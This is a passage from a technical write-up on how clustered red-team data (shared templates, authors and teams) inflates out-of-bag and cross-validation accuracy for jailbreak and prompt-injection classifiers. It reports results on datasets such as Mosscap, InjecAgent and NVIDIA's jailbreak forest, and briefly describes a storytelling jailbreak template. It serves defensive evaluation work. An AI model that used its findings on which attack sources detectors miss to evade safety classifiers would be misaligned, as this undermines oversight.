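It is 0 if siblings are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical.

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of the prompts from half of the templates and 50% of those from the other half. Each prompt scores 1 if the classifier misses it and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is 0.3, and each template's average differs from that by 0.2, so the variance between templates is 0.2² = 0.04. Within a template with miss rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the templates with a 10% miss rate and 0.25 for those with a 50% miss rate, or 0.17 on average. The intra-cluster correlation is 0.04 / (0.04 +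 0.17), or about 0.19.

The same number is the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template. The classifier misses both prompts in such a pair 13% of the time (the average of 0.1² and 0.5²), but misses both prompts in an unrelated pair only 9% of the time. If it instead missed every prompt from 30% of the templates and none from the rest, its miss rate would still be 30%, but the correlation would be 1. A second prompt from a template would add no information about the classifier's errors.

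In real data, the miss rates of templates differ partly by chance, and the analyst has to correct for this. With k clusters of m prompts each, the usual estimate is

(B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

where B is m times the variance of the cluster averages, calculated with k − 1 in the denominator, and W is the average variance within clusters, calculated with m − 1. If a classifier misses 0, 1, 3 and 8 prompts from four templates of ten, B is 1.27 and W is 0.128, so the estimate is 0.47. An estimate from only four templates is very uncertain.

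An intra-cluster correlation is specific to the quantity being measured. For the same clusters, it can be high for the text, low for the labels and intermediate for the classifier's mistakes. A developer judging an error rate needs the correlation for the mistakes, and will usually have to estimate it because papers on red-team data rarely report intra-cluster correlations.

### Single-label and mixed-label clusters

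In a single-label cluster, every prompt is harmful or every prompt is harmless. The label then has an intra-cluster correlation of 1, and a classifier can get the whole cluster right by recognising anything the prompts share. A mixed-label cluster contains harmful and harmless prompts built from the same template, such as the dragon template filled with both dangerous tasks and bread-baking, so a classifier can't separate them by recognising the template. If every template were half harmful, the correlation for the label would be 0, even though the texts in each cluster would be nearly identical.

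In many public datasets, every example has the same label. In Fomin's pool, AdvBench (520 blunt requests for harmful help), HarmBench (400 harmful requests) and Mosscap (10,114 attempts to extract a password) are entirely harmful. The Enron corpus of office emails and Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, are entirely harmless.

Other datasets, such as the deepset collection (37% harmful) and Qualifire's (40%), contain both labels, but all the prompts built from a given template could still have the same label. Harmful prompts are more likely to have harmless counterparts with similar wording in WildJailbreak, where about a tenth of the 2,210 prompts in the pool are harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak. XSTest, a public test for excessive refusal, was designed around this contrast and includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

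How a developer defines clusters can also affect whether they mix attacks with harmless prompts. Some LLMail-Inject participants, for example, sent harmless emails to see how the defences reacted. When a language model labelled the emails from the first phase, it marked 9,452 as containing no attack and another 23,911 as uncertain. A cluster of one team's emails may therefore be mixed, whereas a cluster of copies of a single attack is not.

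### Finding clusters when records are missing

The best evidence that two prompts share an author is an identifier the platform recorded when they were written. The 2022 data include an anonymous number for each worker. LLMail-Inject has team numbers and timestamps. Abdelnabi and colleagues advise splitting the data by team and phase to keep near copies out of the test set.

One person can appear under several identifiers. *SemEval-2025 Task 9* (2025), a contest on detecting food hazards, allowed one submission per user, but some participants got round the limit by registering more accounts. People who compete for red-teaming prizes could do the same. Session numbers split people further. Mulla and colleagues started a new session whenever a user paused for more than five minutes, which gave about three sessions per user on each challenge. Team numbers can instead combine several people,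 and LLMail-Inject teams had two members on average. Anonymous numbers also can't show that someone took part in two contests.

Near-duplicate search finds shared wording without any records. The simplest version compares a short fingerprint of each text, but changing one character changes the fingerprint completely. Dziemian and colleagues used fingerprints to remove repeats aimed at the same model in the same scenario, and the 63 simulation attacks remained. A better version counts the short runs of words that two prompts share. It finds filled-in templates but misses translations, paraphrases and encoded text. It can also group unrelated attacks together if they are inside the same long email, so the developer should remove the shared surrounding text first.

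Grouping by embedding can catch paraphrases. To find shared templates, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* compared each successful attack with its 100 nearest neighbours and linked pairs with a similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Dziemian and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8. Both then treated every set of linked prompts as a cluster. A lower threshold finds more related prompts but also creates chains, in which A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. Embeddings also reflect topic, so this method may group prompts from unrelated people who ask about the same poison and separate one person's attacks on two topics.

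The grouping method makes a large difference. Abdelnabi and colleagues applied two methods to the same word statistics. K-means, which puts every prompt into one of a fixed number of groups, was set to produce 500. HDBSCAN, which groups only the prompts in dense regions, found 198 groups and left 92,615 prompts (45%) ungrouped. The researchers take this as a sign of diversity. But only 402 teams wrote all the prompts, so most of the ungrouped ones must still come from the same team as many others.

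Splitting a real cluster is usually a worse mistake than merging two separate ones. A split puts related prompts in both the training and test data, so the estimated error on new clusters tends to be too low. Merging mainly wastes data, though it can also make the test harder than it should be. A developer who is unsure whether two groups of prompts are related should therefore merge them. Developers should also use both identifiers and text similarity to find clusters, because each finds links that the other misses.

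### Labels that are wrong together

Clustering affects the labels as well as the prompts. A rater who thinks a bedtime story can't be dangerous may mark all hundred dragon prompts as harmless, repeating the same mistake in every label.

Raters often disagree about red-team data. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge 1,000 attacks for how well the attacker had got the assistant to say something bad, and compared their ratings with the attacker's own. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

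kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. If raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.49 means that they agree about 75% of the time. The yes/no kappa rose to 0.55 when the researchers excluded the attackers' own ratings.

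These raters judged whether an attack had worked, not whether the prompt was harmful, so agreement on a safety classifier's labels could be higher or lower. Kappa also doesn't show whether the disagreements are scattered or concentrated in a few clusters. Suppose a dataset has ten templates with a hundred prompts each, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are scattered, each template has about ten wrong labels, and the forest will mostly learn the right answer from the other ninety. If all hundred errors fall on one template, the forest learns the wrong answer for that template. Its out-of-bag votes match the wrong labels, so the out-of-bag error counts them as correct.

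A language model that labels prompts can make the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked 200 of their model's labels by hand and found 198 correct. In the other two cases, the model had missed a very indirect attack. Two cases are weak evidence, but a model with this weakness could mislabel every email from a team that specialises in indirect attacks, and 99% accuracy on a random sample would not reveal it. Checking a few prompts from each cluster would be more likely to reveal the problem, especially if the second rater had not seen the first rater's labels.

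## How clustering biases the out-of-bag error

The ordinary out-of-bag error counts the votes of trees that trained on a prompt's siblings. In a cluster of ten, almost every tree that votes on a prompt has trained on at least one of the other nine. The out-of-bag error will usually be lower than the new-cluster error if siblings have the same label, but it can be much higher if they have opposite labels.

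### How a sibling changes a tree's vote

Suppose the dragon template produced two harmful prompts, one about making a poison and one about making a bomb, and a tree trained on the first but not the second. Their embeddings are almost the same, so the bomb prompt passes and fails nearly the same tests as the poison prompt and probably reaches the same leaf. In a tree with no depth limit, every training prompt in that leaf has the same label as the poison prompt. The tree therefore classifies the bomb prompt as harmful, even if it has learned nothing about dangerous requests in general.

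The two prompts separate only when a split uses a feature on which they differ and the threshold falls between their values. Limiting the depth of the trees, or requiring a minimum number of prompts per leaf, weakens the effect of a single sibling because unrelated prompts in the same leaf can outweigh it. These limits help little when a template has hundreds of prompts, because those prompts can fill a leaf by themselves.

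### How many voting trees have trained on a sibling

Take a cluster of m prompts in a training set of n, and consider only the trees that left out one particular prompt from the cluster. In those trees, each of the n draws was equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 prompts, so it missed all m − 1 siblings with probability 1 − (m − 1)/(n − 1). The probability that every draw missed them is

(1 − (m − 1)/(n − 1))ⁿ ≈ 1/eᵐ⁻¹

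if n is much larger than m. The rest of the voting trees, a share of 1 − 1/eᵐ⁻¹, trained on at least one sibling.

To see what this does to the estimate, suppose that a single tree is wrong on 2% of prompts if it has trained on a sibling with the same label, and on 20% if it hasn't (the figures are invented). A prompt from a new cluster has no siblings in the training data, so the tree's new-cluster error is 20%. The average error of the out-of-bag votes is

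2% × (1 − 1/eᵐ⁻¹) + 20% × 1/eᵐ⁻¹

| Prompts in the cluster | Voting trees that trained on a sibling | Average error of out-of-bag votes | New-cluster error of a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 63% | 8.6% | 20% |
| 3 | 86% | 4.4% | 20% |
| 5 | 98% | 2.3% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 2.0% | 20% |

Most of the bias appears once a prompt has even one sibling, meaning another prompt from the same template. If a developer cut every template down to two prompts, the out-of-bag estimate would still be less than half the true error rate.

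Growing more trees doesn't reduce the bias, because the share of voting trees that trained on at least one sibling doesn't depend on the size of the forest. Training each tree on a smaller sample helps a little. If each tree trained on a random 10% of the prompts, that share would be 10% for clusters of two, 61% for clusters of ten and 99% for clusters of fifty. However, trees with so little training data would usually be worse.

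The formula treats all siblings as equally close, which is realistic for attacks that share a template but less so for attacks that share an author. In Ganguli and colleagues' data, the 50 most active workers wrote about 620 attacks each, so every tree that leaves out one of these attacks has trained on others by the same worker. Many of those others will have little in common with the one left out. The size of the bias depends on how many siblings are close enough to change the leaf's label, which may be far fewer than 619.

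### How majority voting changes the bias

The percentages in the table are averages over single trees, but a forest's label is a majority vote, which can make the bias larger or smaller. Suppose 80% of prompts are easy, and every tree gets them right. On the other 20%, a tree is wrong 10% of the time if it has trained on a sibling of the prompt, and always wrong if it hasn't. Single trees then have the same 2% and 20% error rates as before.

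When a hard prompt belongs to a pair, 37% of the voting trees did not train on its sibling, and all of them misclassify it. A tenth of the other 63% also misclassify it, so 43% of the votes are wrong and the majority is right. In a large forest, the out-of-bag error for pairs is therefore close to zero instead of 8.6%. The forest would still misclassify every hard prompt from a new cluster, so its new-cluster error is 20%. In a forest of 100 trees, about 37 trees vote on each prompt. The majority would then be wrong by chance on about a fifth of the hard prompts, and the out-of-bag error would be about 4%.

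Voting can also remove the bias. If trees that trained on the sibling were right about only 70% of hard prompts, 44% of the out-of-bag votes on a hard prompt in a pair would be right. The majority would be wrong, so the out-of-bag error would be the correct 20%. In clusters of five, however, 69% of the votes would be right and the bias would return. It would also return for harmful prompts in pairs if the developer flagged anything that at least 30% of the trees called harmful. The out-of-bag votes would be enough to flag these prompts, but similar prompts from new clusters would get no "harmful" votes.

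### When siblings have opposite labels

The same template can produce a harmful prompt and a harmless one, such as a dragon explaining how to make a poison and a dragon explaining how to bake bread. If a tree has trained on the bread prompt but not the poison prompt, the poison prompt will probably land in the same leaf as the bread prompt, and the tree will classify it as harmless.

Suppose this raises a tree's error rate from 20% to 70% when it has trained on the twin. The average error of the out-of-bag votes is then 63% × 70% + 37% × 20%, or about 52%. This is slightly worse than guessing, even though the trees correctly classify 80% of prompts from new clusters.

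Majority voting can make the gap between the two error rates even larger. If the wrong votes are spread evenly, so that 52% of the out-of-bag votes on each training prompt are wrong, the out-of-bag error approaches 100% as the forest grows. The error on prompts from new clusters approaches zero, because only 20% of the votes on each of them are wrong.

This effect is strongest in pairs. A tree that copied the label of a random sibling would always be wrong in a pair with one harmful and one harmless prompt. It would be wrong 67% of the time in a template with two of each, and 56% of the time in a template with five of each. In larger clusters, trees can also do better than copying. A tree trained on twenty poison prompts and twenty loaf prompts from the dragon template may find an embedding dimension that separates the two. If that rule fails on other templates, the out-of-bag error will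 again be too low.

### Simulations with paired data

Medical researchers often have twins of this kind, because they may take a cancerous and a healthy tissue sample from the same patient. *Random Forest for Paired Data* (Mitchell, Wulff and Gunst, 2016) simulated 6, 10 or 20 subjects, each with two measurements, one labelled A and the other B. Each measurement consisted of 400 variables. In one set of simulations, none of the variables was related to the label, so any classifier should be wrong half the time on new subjects.

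They varied the intra-subject correlation, which is the intra-cluster correlation with subjects as the clusters. Each forest had 1,000 trees, and each tree trained on equal numbers of A and B measurements. They repeated every combination 250 times and tested the forests on new subjects. These are the results for six subjects when the samples were drawn without replacement:

| Intra-subject correlation | Out-of-bag error | Leave-one-out error | Error when leaving out whole subjects | Error on new subjects |
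|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 51% | 47% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 97% | 52% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 to 0.9, varying by variable | 94% | 95% | 51% | 51% |

A small example in the paper shows how a tree can get every out-of-bag label wrong. It has one variable and four subjects, and the tree was trained on one measurement from each. The training measurements were 2.0 and 3.0, labelled A, and 0.3 and 1.2, labelled B, so a cut-off at 1.6 separated them perfectly. The left-out measurements from the same subjects were 2.1 and 3.1, labelled B, and 0.4 and 1.0, labelled A. Each was close to its subject's training measurement and on the same side of the cut-off, but had the opposite label, so the tree got all four wrong.

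Leave-one-out cross-validation had the same bias because it removes one of a subject's two measurements and leaves the other in the training data. Leaving out both measurements removed the bias.

Clustering caused only part of the excess. When Mitchell and colleagues drew the samples with replacement, the out-of-bag error was 62% even at a correlation of zero. The excess at zero correlation is probably the bias that Janitza and Hornung measured in small, balanced data sets with many predictors. Raising the correlation to 0.5 increased the error to 98%, and clustering caused that increase.

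The paper also reports that subtracting the subject's average for each variable from both measurements reverses the bias. The twins then have opposite values, such as 0.3 and −0.3, so a tree trained on one can often classify the other correctly, even if the variable is noise. The out-of-bag error was 0%, but the true error was still about 50%. A developer who subtracts each template's average embedding from its prompts, perhaps to make the classifier ignore the template, could create the same problem in any template with one harmful and one harmless prompt.

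The bias was smaller in real data. The researchers used the chemicals in blood samples from about 40 volunteers to predict whether each volunteer had recently eaten. Each person gave one sample after eating and one while fasting. The out-of-bag error was 15.5%, compared with 9.5% when both of a person's samples were left out together. The chemicals contained a lot of information about the label, so trees could often classify a sample correctly despite having trained on the same person's other sample, which had the opposite label.

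Red-team data rarely consist entirely of twins, but a developer may create some by writing a harmless counterpart to each harmful prompt to reduce false positives. The out-of-bag error could then rise even if the new prompts improved the classifier, and a developer who relied on that error might throw away useful data.

### Simulations with same-label clusters

A typical red-team template produces only harmful prompts, so repeated measurements with the same label are a closer match to it. *An Introspective Comparison of Random Forest-Based Classifiers* (Karpievitch, Hill and colleagues, 2009) studied such measurements in mass spectrometry, which measures the molecules in a blood sample. Laboratories often run the same sample several times, and every run is labeled with the patient's diagnosis.

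Each simulated run had 185 variables, three of which differed between sick and healthy subjects. The researchers combined five intra-cluster correlations (from 0.1 to 0.9), five numbers of subjects (from 10 to 100) and five numbers of runs per subject (from 2 to 10), which made 125 kinds of training set. They repeated the simulation 200 times. For each training set they grew two forests of 2,001 trees each, an ordinary one and one that sampled whole subjects for each tree, and tested both on 100 new subjects.

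The two forests classified new subjects about equally well, but clustering biased the ordinary forest's own error estimate, which the abstract describes as "severely underestimated". Karpievitch and colleagues conclude that ordinary forests are reasonable for clustered data if the error rate comes from a separate test set.

Accuracy on new subjects fell as the correlation rose, because further runs from the same subject added less information. A higher correlation also makes it easier for a tree to classify a left-out run using other runs from the same subject. The out-of-bag error is therefore probably most misleading when the forest is least accurate on new subjects.

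The main text of that article does not give the size of the underestimate, but Cánovas-García (2017) measured similar gaps in classifying land use from aerial and satellite images of two areas of Spain and one of Ecuador. The training data came from patches of ground, each with a single label and an average of about 60 to 270 pixels or image segments. With clusters of that size, essentially every tree that votes on a pixel or segment has trained on another from the same patch.

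The study used kappa to measure agreement between the forest's labels and the correct ones. The out-of-bag kappas were 0.97, 0.99 and 0.76, but those on separate patches were only 0.73, 0.84 and 0.59. In the first area, the researchers had chosen the training patches by hand and the test patches at random, which could explain some of the gap. But leaving out one whole training patch at a time also produced much higher errors than the out-of-bag method, so clustering must account for much of the gap.

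The bias also affected the choice of settings. In two of the three areas, a developer who picked the number of variables with the best out-of-bag accuracy would have kept far fewer than did best on separate patches. A forest apparently needs only a handful of variables to recognise a patch it has trained on, but more to recognise the same kind of land elsewhere. Similarly, a developer who uses the out-of-bag error to choose between embedding models could pick one that captures an attacker's style over one that captures the meaning of the request.

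### A formula for the bias

Both kinds of bias arise because the left-out prompt and the new prompt are related to the training data in different ways. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) gave a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation is suitable for correlated data, using squared error. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) extended it to any measure of error. Cross-validation is right on average if a new example and the training set have the same joint distribution as a left-out example and the rest of the data. Correlation within the training data therefore does no harm if new examples are correlated with the training data in the same way.

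These results are about cross-validation, but they apply approximately to a large forest, whose out-of-bag error is almost equal to its leave-one-out error.

Yuval and Rosset also derive the size of the bias. Let y be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and let ŷ be 1 if the classifier flags the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. For the ordinary error rate, their result amounts to

true error − estimated error = 2 × (covariance of ŷ and y for left-out prompts − covariance of ŷ and y for new prompts)

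The covariance measures how closely the classifier's labels follow the correct ones. It is the share of prompts that are both harmful and flagged, minus the share expected if flagging were unrelated to harmfulness.

Suppose half the prompts are harmful and the classifier has the same error rate on each class. With an error of 20% on new prompts, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. For the same-label pairs in the table, the out-of-bag votes have an error of 8.6% and a covariance of 0.207. The formula gives 2 × (0.207 − 0.15), or 11.4 percentage points, which matches the gap between 20% and 8.6%. For the twins, the covariance of the out-of-bag votes is −0.008, and the formula gives about −32 points. Siblings therefore make the estimate too low when they help the trees predict the left-out label correctly, and too high when they lead the trees to predict the wrong label.

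The derivation assumes that labels are correlated across examples but predictors are independent. Red-team prompts violate this assumption because their embeddings are clustered too. The formula still holds exactly if half the prompts are harmful, or if the classifier flags the same share of left-out prompts as of new ones. Otherwise, it needs an extra term for the difference between those shares.

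To estimate the bias, the paper fits a statistical model of how clusters affect labels, simulates new labels from it many times, and retrains the classifier on each simulated set, with shortcuts for some kinds of model. The statistical model would be hard to specify for red-team prompts, because the label depends on the meaning of the text and each attacker has different habits, so leaving out whole clusters will usually be simpler.

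### A few stray siblings are enough

Leaving out whole clusters works only if the developer has identified them correctly. In *On the Interaction Effects Between Prediction and Clustering*, Barnes and Dubrawski (2018) analysed what happens when some members of a test cluster end up in the training data by mistake. They proved that the estimated error falls as more members leak in and, under stronger conditions, that the first few leaks lower it most. They observed both patterns in all the data they examined, which covered Parkinson's disease, heart disease, the US census and a video game.

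The bootstrap gives a similar result for forests. If a developer holds out a whole template but overlooks one close paraphrase, about 63% of the trees will have that paraphrase in their samples. With the invented error rates from before, the trees' average error on prompts that resemble it would be 8.6% instead of 20%.

Barnes and Dubrawski conclude that leaks always make the estimate too optimistic, which seems to contradict the paired data. Their proof assumes that the method has produced the best classifier it could for the population the training data came from. A fully grown tree that copies the label of a single twin is far from the best, and they note that counterexamples exist when the assumption fails. The proof is more reliable for large clusters and heavily restricted classifiers than for small mixed-label clusters and deep trees.

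### Why the two class-specific rates have different biases

The two rates have different denominators, so the same number of extra mistakes changes them by very different amounts when one class is much rarer than the other.

Galinkin and Sablotny's pool has 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 harmless prompts. Suppose a forest flags the same number of prompts whether or not it has trained on their siblings, but without siblings it misses 158 more jailbreaks and flags 158 more harmless prompts. The out-of-bag false negative rate is then too low by ten percentage points, and the false positive rate by only about one. Yuval and Rosset derive the same relationship in general, with corrections that divide the same difference in covariances by the share of jailbreaks for the false negative rate and by the share of harmless prompts for the false positive rate.

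The classes may also be clustered to different degrees. If the harmful prompts come from templates with ten prompts each and the harmless ones come from unrelated users, the trees in the table would have an out-of-bag false negative rate of 2% and a false positive rate of 20%, although both rates are 20% on new clusters. The opposite pattern is also possible, for example in Fomin's pool, where only harmless prompts had exact copies in other datasets.

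In templates that contain both labels, the estimated false negative and false positive rates can be biased in opposite directions. Suppose every template has nine harmful prompts and three harmless ones, and trees trained on prompts from a template tend to classify all its prompts as harmful. They might miss 2% of its harmful prompts and flag 70% of its harmless ones. The overall out-of-bag error would be 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 70%, or 19%. If both rates are 20% on new clusters, the overall estimate looks accurate, but the estimated false negative rate is a tenth of the true rate.

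The land-use study also found large differences between classes. In one of the Spanish areas, the out-of-bag method estimated that almost none of the pixels the forest labelled as bare soil were mislabelled. When Cánovas-García left out whole patches, the figure was slightly more than 80%. Bare soil had only four training patches, with 118 pixels between them, so leaving out a patch removed a large part of the class's training data. Similarly, if only two or three red-teamers have used a new attack technique, its prompts could have a very low out-of-bag error even if the classifier would miss most attacks from the next person to try it.

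### When the ordinary estimate is valid

The ordinary out-of-bag error is a fair estimate of new-cluster error if every cluster has only one prompt, because the training data then can't include other prompts from the same cluster as the test prompt. A developer could keep only one prompt per cluster, but this would shrink a dataset of fifty templates with a hundred prompts each from 5,000 prompts to 50. The remaining prompts could also still share an attacker or a campaign.

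The estimate is also fair if siblings are no more alike than unrelated prompts. In the simulations by Mitchell and colleagues, the out-of-bag error was 53% and the true error was 51% when the intra-subject correlation was zero, although every subject still contributed two measurements. Two prompts by the same person cause no problem if their embeddings and labels are as unrelated as those of prompts by different people. It isn't enough for the labels alone to be uncorrelated. If near-identical prompts had labels assigned by a coin toss, a tree that copied a sibling's label would be wrong half the time, even if it could do much better on new templates. As a rough check, a developer can find each prompt's nearest neighbour by embedding and count how often it is a sibling. A count far above chance means the condition fails.

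In the third case, the classifier's inputs in deployment come from the same clusters as the training data, in the same proportions. The out-of-bag error then estimates same-cluster error, which is the right error to measure for that use. The leaked dragon template is an example, if the people filling its slot choose tasks like those in the training data.

Even for this purpose, the estimate is slightly off when clusters are small. A left-out prompt from a same-label pair has one sibling in the training data, while a new prompt from the same template has two. With the error rates in the table, a tree's average error would be 4.4% on the new prompt, compared with 8.6% out of bag. In clusters of ten, the two figures are nearly equal. The mismatch is worse for twins, because the left-out prompt's only sibling has the opposite label, while a new prompt from the template has one sibling with each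 label.

The out-of-bag error weights every prompt equally, so large clusters affect it more than small ones. Suppose a forest misses 1% of the prompts from a template with 1,000 prompts, and 10% of the prompts from each of fifty templates with ten prompts. The out-of-bag false negative rate is 4%. If attackers use all 51 templates equally often, the forest will miss 9.8% of their prompts.

Real traffic will usually include attacks from both familiar and new clusters. If 70% of attacks come from familiar clusters, where the classifier misses 2%, and 30% come from new ones, where it misses 20%, the overall false negative rate is 7.4%. The developer can estimate the 2% from out-of-bag votes, but needs an evaluation that leaves out whole clusters to estimate the 20%, and records of how the system is attacked to estimate the 70%.

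## How far random splits overstate real safety classifiers

No published study appears to have compared a forest's out-of-bag error with its grouped error on red-team data. Most of the evidence on real safety classifiers comes from comparing random cross-validation, or a random held-out test, with a test on sources absent from training. This evidence is still relevant to out-of-bag error, because random splits put siblings in both the training and test data, much as bootstrap sampling does.

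Five-fold cross-validation holds out a random fifth of the prompts in each fold. If a held-out prompt has one sibling, that sibling is in the training data about 80% of the time, compared with about 63% for the trees that cast out-of-bag votes. In larger clusters, at least one sibling is almost always in the training data under either method. If random cross-validation greatly underestimates a classifier's error, the out-of-bag estimate for a forest trained on the same prompts is probably much too low as well.

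### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful, and trained linear probes on the activations of four language models. The main comparison was between five-fold cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. (One very small dataset had the same format as a larger one, so Fomin merged the two for this test.)

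The study measures performance mainly by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For each threshold, the ROC curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. It doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common harmful prompts are.

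| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For the Llama model, a random held-out test gave an AUC of 0.997, so it was no more informative than cross-validation. The probe ranked a harmless prompt as more harmful than a harmful one 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on left-out datasets. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points (0.01 AUC each) across the four models, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. These gaps may be slightly too small, because Fomin chose which layer of each language model to use by its accuracy on the left-out datasets.

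Six of the datasets come with an official test set, which allows a comparison one dataset at a time. These are the error rates for the Llama probe:

| Dataset | Share harmful | Error on the official test set | Error when the dataset is left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 5.5% | 30.9% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 0.5% | 20.6% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 18.0 |
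| Enron | 0% | 0.8% | 17.4% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 2.5 |
| Safeguard | 30% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.2 |

The two error rates for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts, so small gaps could be due to chance. The deepset test has only 116 prompts, few enough for chance alone to produce a gap of 2.5 points. The large gaps are far bigger than chance would explain. Mosscap contains only attempts to extract a password, so its error rate is a false negative rate. A developer who relied on the official test set would expect the classifier to miss one attempt in 200, but a classifier that had never trained on Mosscap missed one in five. Enron contains only harmless office emails, and the share wrongly flagged rose from under 1% to 17%.

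Performance on the other left-out datasets was just as uneven. The Llama probe missed 1% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which are hidden in the output of software tools, but 57% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The results also depended on which language model supplied the activations. A probe on the smallest Qwen model missed every attack in InjecAgent, although its AUC in cross-validation was 0.998.

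A forest could have a larger or smaller gap than these probes. A probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, whereas a deep tree can isolate a small cluster and memorise its label. Fomin also trained a small neural network, which is more flexible than a probe, and its AUC on left-out datasets was lower (0.841 versus 0.912). This suggests flexible classifiers can be worse at generalising to new sources, but the study did not include a forest.

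### Recognising where a prompt came from

A classifier can do well on a random split by learning which dataset a prompt belongs to. Six of the 17 datasets in the leave-one-out test contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for these 11 the source determines the label.

Fomin tested how easy the sources are to recognise by training a separate classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, the classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any one prompt. A classifier that used the activations directly was right 89.1% of the time.

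This shows that the information is available, but not that the safety classifiers use it. Fomin looked for features that a classifier relied on only when a particular dataset was in its training data, and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for the loss. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

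If the classifiers were simply recognising sources, removing that information might help. Fomin tried seven remedies, six on the Llama model and the last one in the table on Gemma:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier in training if a second network can tell which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
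| Weight the prompts so that every dataset counts equally | −1.0 |
| Do the same more mildly, using the square root of each dataset's size | −0.5 |
| Weight the prompts so that every attack category counts equally | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set 22 dataset-dependent features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these changes comes close to closing the gap. Results from the second remedy suggest this is because the directions that identify the source also carry information about harm. Removing 16 random directions instead left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing the source directions raised accuracy by 21 points on the LLMail-Inject emails but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings of each remedy, so better training may still reduce the gap.

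These results matter for a developer who hopes to correct a large gap by reweighting. Reweighting changes how much each source counts in training, but it can't add examples of attacks that no source contains.

### NVIDIA's random forest

The random forest that Galinkin and Sablotny trained at NVIDIA in 2024 is the best-documented forest of this kind, and its results varied widely between tests. They report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms into one number:

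F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

Here "caught" and "missed" are numbers of jailbreaks, and "false alarms" is the number of harmless prompts flagged. If a classifier catches 80 of 100 jailbreaks and flags 20 harmless prompts, its F1 score is 160/200, or 0.80. A perfect classifier scores 1. Harmless prompts that the classifier lets through don't affect the score.

These are the results for the forest with the best average, which used the Snowflake embedding:

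| Test | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | | | 0.97 |
| Random held-out fifth | 21.9% | 0.9% | 0.83 |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% | 0.28 |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% | 0.96 |

Sibling leakage can't explain the drop from 0.97 to 0.83 if both tests used random splits, because siblings should have leaked into both. Choosing the forest's settings by their cross-validation scores would make the first number somewhat too high, but probably not by 14 points. With an embedding from Meta, the forest's scores also ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 across the five parts, which is too wide a range for chance if each part held 250 or more jailbreaks. The paper explains neither the drop nor the range, so its cross-validation scores are weak evidence.

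The forest had not been trained on data from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. The published rates match a test with 91 jailbreaks and about 5,000 other prompts, in which the forest caught 17 jailbreaks and flagged 12 harmless prompts. F1 fell partly because jailbreaks are rare in this data. If the forest had kept its error rates from the random held-out fifth, its F1 score on ToxicChat would have been about 0.68. The rest of the fall, from 0.68 to 0.28, reflects a false negative rate almost four times as high as on the held-out fifth. Some of those misses may be labelling errors, since Galinkin and Sablotny thought ToxicChat contained slightly fewer real jailbreaks than its labels indicate.

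A second forest, trained on the same prompts with an NVIDIA embedding, performed almost identically to the first on the random held-out fifth. It missed 23.8% of jailbreaks and also flagged 0.9% of harmless prompts. On ToxicChat it missed only 29.7% of jailbreaks, but it flagged 4.6% of harmless prompts, about 19 times the first forest's rate. A developer who compared the two embeddings using a random test or out-of-bag error would have seen almost no sign of this difference.

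The forest's high score on JailbreakHub, which the paper calls the most realistic of its tests, may not show that the forest generalises, because the test prompts may also be in its training data. The paper credits both JailbreakHub and its main training source to the same researchers. *In-The-Wild Jailbreak Prompts on LLMs* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks, gathered with a framework called JailbreakHub. NVIDIA's paper lists 1,405 jailbreaks and 15,140 other prompts in its main training source. The matching numbers suggest that NVIDIA trained on the same collection and that its table counts the jailbreaks twice.

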